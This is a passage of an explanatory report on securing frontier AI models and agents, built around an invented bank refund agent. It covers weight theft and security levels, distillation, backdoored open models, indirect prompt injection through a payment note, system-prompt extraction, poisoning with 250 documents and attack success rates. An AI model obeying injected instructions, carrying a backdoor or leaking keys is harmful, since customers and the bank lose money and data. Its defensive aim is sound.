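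Output limits also restrict customers, because their answers leave through the same connection. At thirteen kilobits a second, everyone the site serves would share about 260 words of plain English a second. The bank's agent alone could use a noticeable part of that on a busy day. This explains why some of RAND's experts called output limits an incredibly useful tool, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

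Compression can help the defender because text shrinks far more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply. This could work for a yes-or-no decision on a refund, but it would be less suitable for a customer who wants the strongest model to write a long program.

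A developer also has to add up its limits across sites. A thief inside ten data centres, each limited to one megabit a second, could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days. The limits won't stop somebody from carrying out a hard drive, stealing a forgotten copy from an unrestricted server, or hijacking the developer's own machines to run the model there.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

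SL3 doesn't protect a developer from a foreign intelligence agency targeting its model. At SL4, RAND assumes such an attacker may know about software flaws years before the public does. The developer therefore can't rely on software alone for its most important safeguards. A cable that physically can't carry much data is safer than a program that limits data transfer, because an attacker who takes over the computer can switch off the program.

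SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the chip's hardware. The chip would run only approved code and release only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for regular use on AI chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relies on the main processor and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks.

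RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. The draft, like RAND's SL3 standard, builds on SP 800-53. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose.

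In this design, the weights stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested and signed code. Anything too big for the enclave's outgoing limit must leave on an encrypted drive, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Staff with the highest clearance work in pairs. The drafters don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough for this without the government's help. They leave specific measures against misbehaving AI models to a later version.

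RAND has become more optimistic about securing models that developers have already trained. In 2024 it said that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running such models. Developers could build these facilities today with proven technology, including "data diodes" that let data travel in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. They would be a poor fit for the bank's agent, which needs a constant internet connection to the model.

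Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of SL5 to be a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. Using such a model inside the company may be worth more than selling it. A developer could therefore protect its most capable model at a higher security level than the model it sells to the bank. This would make sense as long as the model on sale isn't dangerous enough to need the same protection.

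### What developers say about their own security

Customers can't look up a developer's security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate of developers' levels because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

The developers' published commitments from 2025 describe their security in different ways, which makes them difficult to compare:

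| Developer | What it said in 2025 | Use of RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It had more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, aimed mainly at non-state attackers | None, though the target resembles SL3 without the most sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | It recommended stronger security as a model reached specified dangerous abilities | Direct, from SL2 for help with weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for automating AI research |
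| OpenAI | It required layered defences, restricted access and independent audits for models with "high" capability | None |

Anthropic described safeguards it had in place, while Google DeepMind recommended levels for models that passed a threshold, so the table doesn't show that either company was more secure. Anthropic's exclusion is significant because it left out insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that handle the weights, but RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

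Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that limits outgoing data, but relies on Anthropic's own account. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are supposed to state which attackers they defend against, but neither the code nor California's SB 53 gives the bank a way to test whether a limit on data leaving a data centre in Oregon works.

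Publishing a detailed description of the defences would help a thief, and RAND treats some details of an SL4 system as sensitive even inside the company. It would be better to let a trusted assessor see everything, attack the system and publish a short result. RAND's 262 controls could give assessors a common list to work from, though a system that passed all of them on paper might still be vulnerable to a skilled criminal.

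The government could also play a larger part. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for frontier AI. The American think tank IFP wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A trial would settle some of the disagreements among RAND's experts about the burden of security measures, because researchers could measure how much the restrictions slow their work.

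Until then, the bank can ask the developer for an outside assessor's statement that gives the level tested, the date and which copies of the weights the test covered. A theft wouldn't directly cost the bank money, but a criminal with the weights could try out thousands of fake complaints without the developer noticing, then send the bank's agent only the ones that worked.

### Copying a model without stealing it

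A developer can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who collect the outputs in breach of the seller's terms.

In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of disguised accounts to extract American models' abilities, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal security warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens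 from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. If one route was blocked, software automatically switched to another. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

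Some details in the warning are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors and oddities are a reason not to rely on the warning for exactly which models were distilled to train which others, but they don't refute its central accusation.

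Access controls on the weights don't prevent distillation, because the distiller needs only the outputs that the developer sells to customers. Even a strict limit on outgoing data may not help. Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the hypothetical developer's one-terabyte model, which is within RAND's example limit of 5% a year. The distiller still has to pay to train its own model, but that model may have the abilities it wanted.

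RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors in 2024. Its SL3 safeguards included limits on each customer's use and searches for suspicious patterns across accounts, which protect the service around the model. The agencies likewise recommend looking for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, since each may see only a small part of a campaign.

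The recommended response is more troubling for honest customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a developer can vary its answers to suspected distillers, reduce the depth of reasoning or move them to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy makes the defence more effective because a distiller who knew about the change could open a new account.

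The bank's dispute agent could easily look suspicious, because it sends thousands of similar requests at all hours, every day of the year. If the developer secretly moved it to a weaker model, the agent might start refunding the wrong people, and the bank's engineers would search their own software for a fault that wasn't there. The bank should tell the developer what traffic to expect and negotiate a contract that forbids secret changes to a verified customer's service. The developer can agree to this at little risk, because it knows who the bank is and can audit its use.

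### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their weights and then no longer have to keep them secret. RAND says securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they secure their weights likewise applies to unreleased weights. Developers still have to protect the weights until release, since they might decide after testing that the model is too dangerous to publish.

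That last round of tests is more important for an open model because the developer can't withdraw the model or add a filter after release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Only one family followed all four of the evaluation practices they checked, and most followed none. The researchers proposed these practices themselves, so the developers hadn't necessarily broken a rule, but most had not adapted their testing to the risks of open release.

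Integrity and availability still matter after publication, but they become the user's responsibility. If the bank replaced the hosted model with an open one, it could fill in several blanks in its AIBOM, including the hardware and a digital fingerprint of the weights. It could also keep the same version for as long as it liked. But it would have to provide the monitoring, filters and backup servers that the American developer used to supply.

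Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where an open model came from before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Someone may have altered the file before reposting it, and the changes can weaken the model's safeguards without affecting its performance. A cryptographic signature lets a company confirm that its copy matches the one the developer published. If there is no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

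A valid signature can't rule out a backdoor added during the publisher's own training. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. When the researchers ran it as a coding agent, a trigger caused it to disclose a project's passwords and keys. A publisher could have signed that file like any other, so the bank would still need to restrict what the agent's account can do, even if the fingerprint matched.

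If the bank retrained an open model on its customers' complaints, the new weights might reproduce names or account details from those complaints. The bank would have to guard its version as carefully as the complaints themselves, even though anyone could still download the original model.

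## Defending against attacks through prompts and training data

The bank's agent has to read text from strangers to do its job, and the model behind it was trained on text from strangers. An attacker who adds the right words to what the agent reads or to the training data may be able to steer the agent without breaking into a computer. Securing the model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the bank and the developer let this text in on purpose.

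### What the attacker controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. The bank examples are invented.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | How it might affect the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads while it works | A complaint or receipt contains an instruction to approve a refund |
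| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Planted web pages teach the model to trust a certain kind of fake document |
| Backdoor | Training data, or the model itself | The model behaves normally until a complaint contains a secret trigger phrase |
| Extraction of private data | Questions to the model, or text that it reads | The agent repeats another customer's details |

Someone can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data or by altering the finished model, as ProjectDiscovery did with Qwen. The bank can do a lot about prompt injection, since it decides what the agent reads and is allowed to do. Only the developer can keep poisoned documents out of the original training data.

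A prompt injection is direct if the person using the system writes it, and indirect if a third party hides it in something the model will read. For example, a fraudster could send a customer a small payment with an instruction in the note field. If the customer later disputes the payment, the AI agent handling the complaint reads the note when it looks up the transaction. A filter on the complaint form would not detect this attack, because the instruction is in the payment note.

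Models memorise some of their training data and can leak private information from it. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attached it to the wrong person. Attackers who already know part of a record can extract more of it.

Attackers can also extract the text given to the model, including its standing instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, asking a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the instructions. The bank should assume that customers can read the agent's instructions, and keep passwords and fraud-detection rules out of those instructions.

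### Why the fix for databases doesn't work for models

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and an attacker who types part of a command into a web form can sometimes get the database to run it.

| Step | Database | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer writes an instruction | Find the customer with this name | Assess this complaint |
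| The attacker supplies the missing text | A name followed by characters that the database reads as a new command | A complaint that includes a sentence worded as an instruction |
| The system processes the result | It runs both commands | It predicts the next token from all the text, and may follow the attacker's sentence |
| The programmer adds a defence | The program sends the command and the name separately | The program puts labels around the complaint to mark it as data |
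| The attacker tries again | The database treats the whole entry as an odd name | The model is less likely to obey, but the labels are only more text |

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model has no internal boundary between the two. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025 that developers may therefore never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. OpenAI acknowledged the same possibility that month.

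Vassilev and colleagues compared the two flaws and were right that both come from mixing data with instructions. David C objects that the comparison may lead engineers to expect a complete fix. They might then install a product that promises one and give the agent more power than it should have.

David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. The bank's agent fits this description because it can issue refunds and the customer can't.

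This view of the model shifts attention from the attacker's wording to what the agent is allowed to do. A filter that blocks known attack phrases is weak because attackers can keep rewording an instruction or switch from English to Tamil. Other defences train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or use a second model to detect injections. These make attacks harder, but attackers can sometimes get past the second model too.

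SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed the software industry towards safer defaults. David C fears that companies will repeat the pattern by building AI into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

### How often injection succeeds

The best public measurements come from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The contest had 41 scenarios, with agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the injected text made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read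 and leave it out of the summary.

Contestants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against several families of models, so a fraudster may be able to reuse them when the bank changes supplier.

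These rates don't show how often real attacks succeed. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a fraudster would have to find out how the bank's agent works. But the contestants could inject text only once in each conversation, and a bank customer can usually reply to the agent and try again.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report results from a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic published in July 2026. The benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

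| Model | Attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

A single attack attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on this benchmark. Progress since late 2025 has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that very strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% within 100 attempts. Those figures come from a different test, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

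Software around a model can help block attacks as much as the model itself does. When Claude Opus 5 operated a web browser, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. With two extra safeguards, one checking incoming text and the other blocking risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If it were 1%, 129 independent tests would still show no successful attacks about a quarter of the time. Dziemian and colleagues also note that attackers have adapted to and beaten some defences that had stopped every attack in earlier tests.

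Gray Swan repeatedly runs its contest with help from British and American government institutes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the harms the contest covers include unintended financial transactions, and a separate contest offers prizes for attacking agents equipped with the software that companies use. The bank would learn more from the second contest's results than from a test of the model alone.

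### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

An attacker can poison a model long before the bank sends its first request. Researchers used to assume the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The number would grow with the dataset, so the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

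Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

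The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In smaller experiments, including one with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The pattern held for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. There, the trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

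Souly and colleagues did not show that somebody could poison a frontier model this way. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. More training on clean data also gradually weakened the German backdoor. Gibberish is simple to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent approve one kind of refund might take many more examples.

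A developer would still struggle to find poisoned documents by checking samples. If its staff read one training document in every 10,000, they would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and they would then have to recognise it.

If the bank fine-tuned a model on past disputes, it would face a similar problem, because its customers wrote the complaints. A fraudster could file hundreds of small, valid claims that all contain the same odd phrase, hoping the model would learn to associate the phrase with payment. This would be harder than the attack in the study, where the researchers controlled the model's example answers as well as the questions. The bank can make it harder still by limiting how many training examples come from any one customer or group of linked accounts.

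### Security routines that don't fit a model

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, that applies to particular versions of a product. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, called a CVSS score, and companies often fix the highest-scoring flaws first. This system can handle an AI product if the flaw belongs to that product. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3, for a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email that caused Copilot to leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

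That CVE number covered one way to get data out of one product, not the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in an email. NIST's taxonomy also has identifiers, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, but they label types of attack, so the bank can't use one to look up whether its model is affected. Anyone who quotes them should check for corrections, because NIST has found an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index.

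Severity scores have a similar problem. CVSS distinguishes easy attacks from difficult ones, but it cannot record that an attack works once in 500 attempts. It does let an organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances. For an agent, that adjustment would matter more than the original score, because the harm depends heavily on how the organisation uses the model.

Patching is also less reliable, because a reworded injection may still work on a model trained to resist the original. Poisoning is even harder to undo, because deleting the bad documents from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch or from a copy saved before the poisoning. Approximate "unlearning" methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees.

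A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, usually by running old inputs and expecting the same outputs. A model can give two differently worded answers that are both correct, or reject an injection in one run and obey it in the next, so the bank should run each test many times and compare failure rates. It also needs to test the model in its own setting, because a model that is better overall can be worse at one job. Claude Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in a browser without the extra safeguards, Sonnet 5 was safer, with 0.93% of attacks succeeding.

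Penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission, often end in a pass or a fail. That verdict can be misleading for an AI model because the result can depend on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%.

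A useful test report would give the success rate, the number of attempts, the tools available to the agent, the safeguards in use and whether the testers could adapt their attacks. It should also have an expiry date. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests measure a model's weaknesses only at a particular moment, and may miss those that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

### Designing the agent for a model that attackers can fool

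Since attackers will sometimes succeed, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to treat a model as an untrusted part of the system. The bank's payment system should therefore check every request from the agent as if a stranger had typed it. Ordinary code can confirm that the transaction exists, that nobody has already refunded it and that the refund is no larger than the original payment. It can also restrict refunds to the account that made the payment, which would stop an injected instruction from redirecting the money to a fraudster.

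The next step is to limit the agent's permissions. David C recommends that when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it, a rule taken from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading one customer's complaint could then see only that customer's records, so it couldn't leak anyone else's.

Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from doing its main job. Customers can't approve their own refunds, so an agent that has just read a customer's complaint couldn't approve one either. The bank could require a person to approve every payment, or knowingly break the rule for small refunds and accept some fraud.

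A middle way, described by Vassilev and colleagues, is to use several models with different permissions. One model reads the complaint and fills in a short form with a transaction number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A second model or an ordinary program, which never receives the complaint, checks the form against the bank's records and decides whether to pay. An injection can still make the first model choose a false reason, but a dishonest customer could do the same when filling in the form. Because the second stage doesn't receive details that don't fit the form, unusual complaints would have to go to a person.

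Human approval is appropriate for larger refunds, but the approval screen should show the employee the original complaint and the ledger entry, taken directly from the bank's systems. The contestants in Gray Swan's competition kept their attacks out of the agent's final answer, so an employee who reads only the agent's summary may approve what the attacker wanted.

The bank should also log the agent's full input, output and tool requests, and look closely at the requests that fail. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so early failures can expose them. In the contest, about one in 31 attempts succeeded. But a careful fraudster could practise on the same model through a separate account, where only the developer could notice.

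To defend against poisoning, both companies need records of where their training data came from. Many training datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy a lapsed web address and replace the page there. If the dataset's publisher also provides a digital fingerprint of each page, the developer can detect the switch. Fingerprints won't reveal a page that was already poisoned when the publisher made the list, but if someone later identifies a bad source, the developer can use records of which documents went into each model to work out which models to retrain.

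The bank can do the same on a smaller scale. It should remove names and account numbers from complaints before using them for fine-tuning, record which complaints it used, and keep the earlier version of the model. It should protect the agent's reference documents just as carefully, because researchers have shown that an attacker can manipulate a model's answers by poisoning a single document in a searchable collection.

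### The risk that remains

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 disputes a day and 100 of them contain an injection. If the bank's model and safeguards resisted single attempts as well as Claude Opus 5 did, about one attack would succeed every five days. With a limit of 10,000 rupees per dispute, the bank would lose at most about 730,000 rupees a year, which it could probably accept.

That average is reassuring only if the attacks are unrelated. A fraudster who found wording that worked could use it from 500 accounts in one afternoon and take up to five million rupees before anyone noticed. The accounts would need real payments to dispute, but accomplices could create these by paying one another.

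The bank therefore needs a limit on the agent's total refunds as well as on each dispute. Once the agent has paid out 200,000 rupees in an hour, the payment system could hold all further refunds for human approval. Attackers could trigger this limit deliberately and leave honest customers waiting, so the bank would need enough staff to clear the queue. A manager would also have to decide how much delay and how much fraud the bank can tolerate. David C advises that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

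The risk from a backdoor is harder to estimate, because the bank can't test for a trigger phrase it doesn't know. The hourly limit would still cap the loss, since the payment system applies it regardless of why the agent requests a refund. The limit would work equally well if the agent exceeded its task with no attacker involved.

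## Limiting the harm a model's hacking ability does to others

The safeguards described so far protect the developer, the bank and the bank's customers, but not a company that has never used the developer's model and runs software with a flaw the model could find. A criminal with an ordinary account could ask the model to search for such flaws and write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in).

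Developers try to block requests for help with hacking, and NIST's draft AI 800-1 covers how to do so. Governments have also responded by testing the most capable models before release and by trying to get everyone else to fix their systems faster. The United States is doing both, while India has concentrated on getting systems fixed faster.

### Testing before release

Testing in the United States began with voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

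On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the intelligence agencies a much larger role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

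Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as 30 days before release. The public may therefore wait longer. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement.

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about models in one place, which would attract spies.

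Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), then told a few technology companies that they wouldn't publish it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the developers have to release the results or reveal who took part. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive called the process "productive". In November the government declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

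### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government didn't need a voluntary framework to do this. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

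Commerce withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added more safeguards first.

Export law was poorly suited to this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a customer who hasn't yet asked a question has only potential access to the answer, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access doesn't count as releasing technology. The bureau could have tried listing the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

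Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold. The government also acted after customers had started to depend on the models. These are good arguments for testing before release, but they also make the word "voluntary" harder to believe. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of government-vetted users, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration.

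The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", but legally that goes too far. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have created a mandatory permit without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. However, the order's promise not to require licences covers only its own testing provisions, and Commerce acted under a different law. A developer has to consider this when deciding whether to submit its next model.

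The episode also matters for the Indian bank, because the US government could treat all its staff and customers as foreign. If its agent had run on Fable 5, the bank would have lost the model for 19 days, but it had planned to handle disputes by hand for only three. At 10,000 disputes a day, it would have faced about 190,000 without the agent. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) discusses the American measures as a problem of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government's permission. A single bank can't solve that problem, but it can test a second model in advance and keep the agent's software compatible with both. An open model on the bank's own servers would be the safest fallback, even if it were less capable, because the US government couldn't switch it off.

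### Secrecy about the tests

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a power grid's control system has to include realistic ways of doing so, and publishing them would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. A columnist at Semafor adds that knowing early what models can do is valuable for the government's own offensive and defensive operations, but suspects there isn't much to hide yet because the science of testing models is immature.

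Critics mostly accept that some details should stay classified. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government approved a model on its merits or as a favour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

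Secrecy also affects competition. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government largely excluded open-source developers from the preview. A framework meant to cover every dangerous model will work badly if only the largest companies have read it.

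The critics have the better argument about the criteria. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish what kinds of ability it tests, who can become a trusted partner and how a developer can appeal. Publishing these would help an attacker very little. The results would be of limited use to the bank in any case, because a test of how well a model attacks other systems doesn't measure how well the bank's agent resists a hidden instruction.

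Even excellent tests would not cover every capable model. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products, according to Semafor. A foreign developer can release a similar model for download months later, and anyone can then remove its safeguards. Testing therefore mainly delays misuse, which helps only if other organisations use the delay to fix their systems.

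### CERT-In's three documents

CERT-In began its effort with an advisory on 26 April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding unknown software flaws. The advisory warned that frontier models could find flaws, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with minimal human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). India's finance minister had chaired a meeting that month about the danger to banks, The Indian Express reported. Eleven days before CERT-In's advisory, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) said that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours.

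CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) followed a month later and sets target times for repairing flaws. A "known exploited" flaw is one that attackers have already used somewhere. "Crown-jewel" systems are those whose loss would harm an organisation most.

| Flaw | Target |
|---|---|
| Known exploited, on internet-facing and crown-jewel systems | Contain immediately, then patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
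| Critical, exposed to the outside | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 1 day |
| Known exploited, on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless other safeguards are in place and documented |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, depending on risk |
| No patch available | Isolate the system, restrict access, monitor it more closely or switch off the affected feature until a fix arrives |

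The targets are less demanding than they look, because an organisation can meet most of them without installing a patch. If it takes a vulnerable server off the internet within 12 hours, it has removed the exposure. But CERT-In doesn't specify when the time limits start. A bank could count from when the flaw is published, when an alert arrives or when an engineer reads it, and on a holiday weekend those could be days apart.

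These targets aren't legally binding, but Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that CERT-In, when considering enforcement, has previously asked organisations to show that they followed its advisories. A bank that misses a target should therefore write down why.

The third document, the 10 June guidelines for suppliers, covers how quickly product makers should produce patches. Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical equipment, such as factory machines.

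| Severity (CVSS score) | AI could probably exploit it: ordinary IT | AI could probably exploit it: OT | Other identified or reported flaws: ordinary IT | Other identified or reported flaws: OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | Emergency release | 7–15 days | 5 days | 15–30 days |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 7 days | 15–30 days | 15 days | 30–60 days |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 14 days | 30–60 days | 30 days | 60–90 days |

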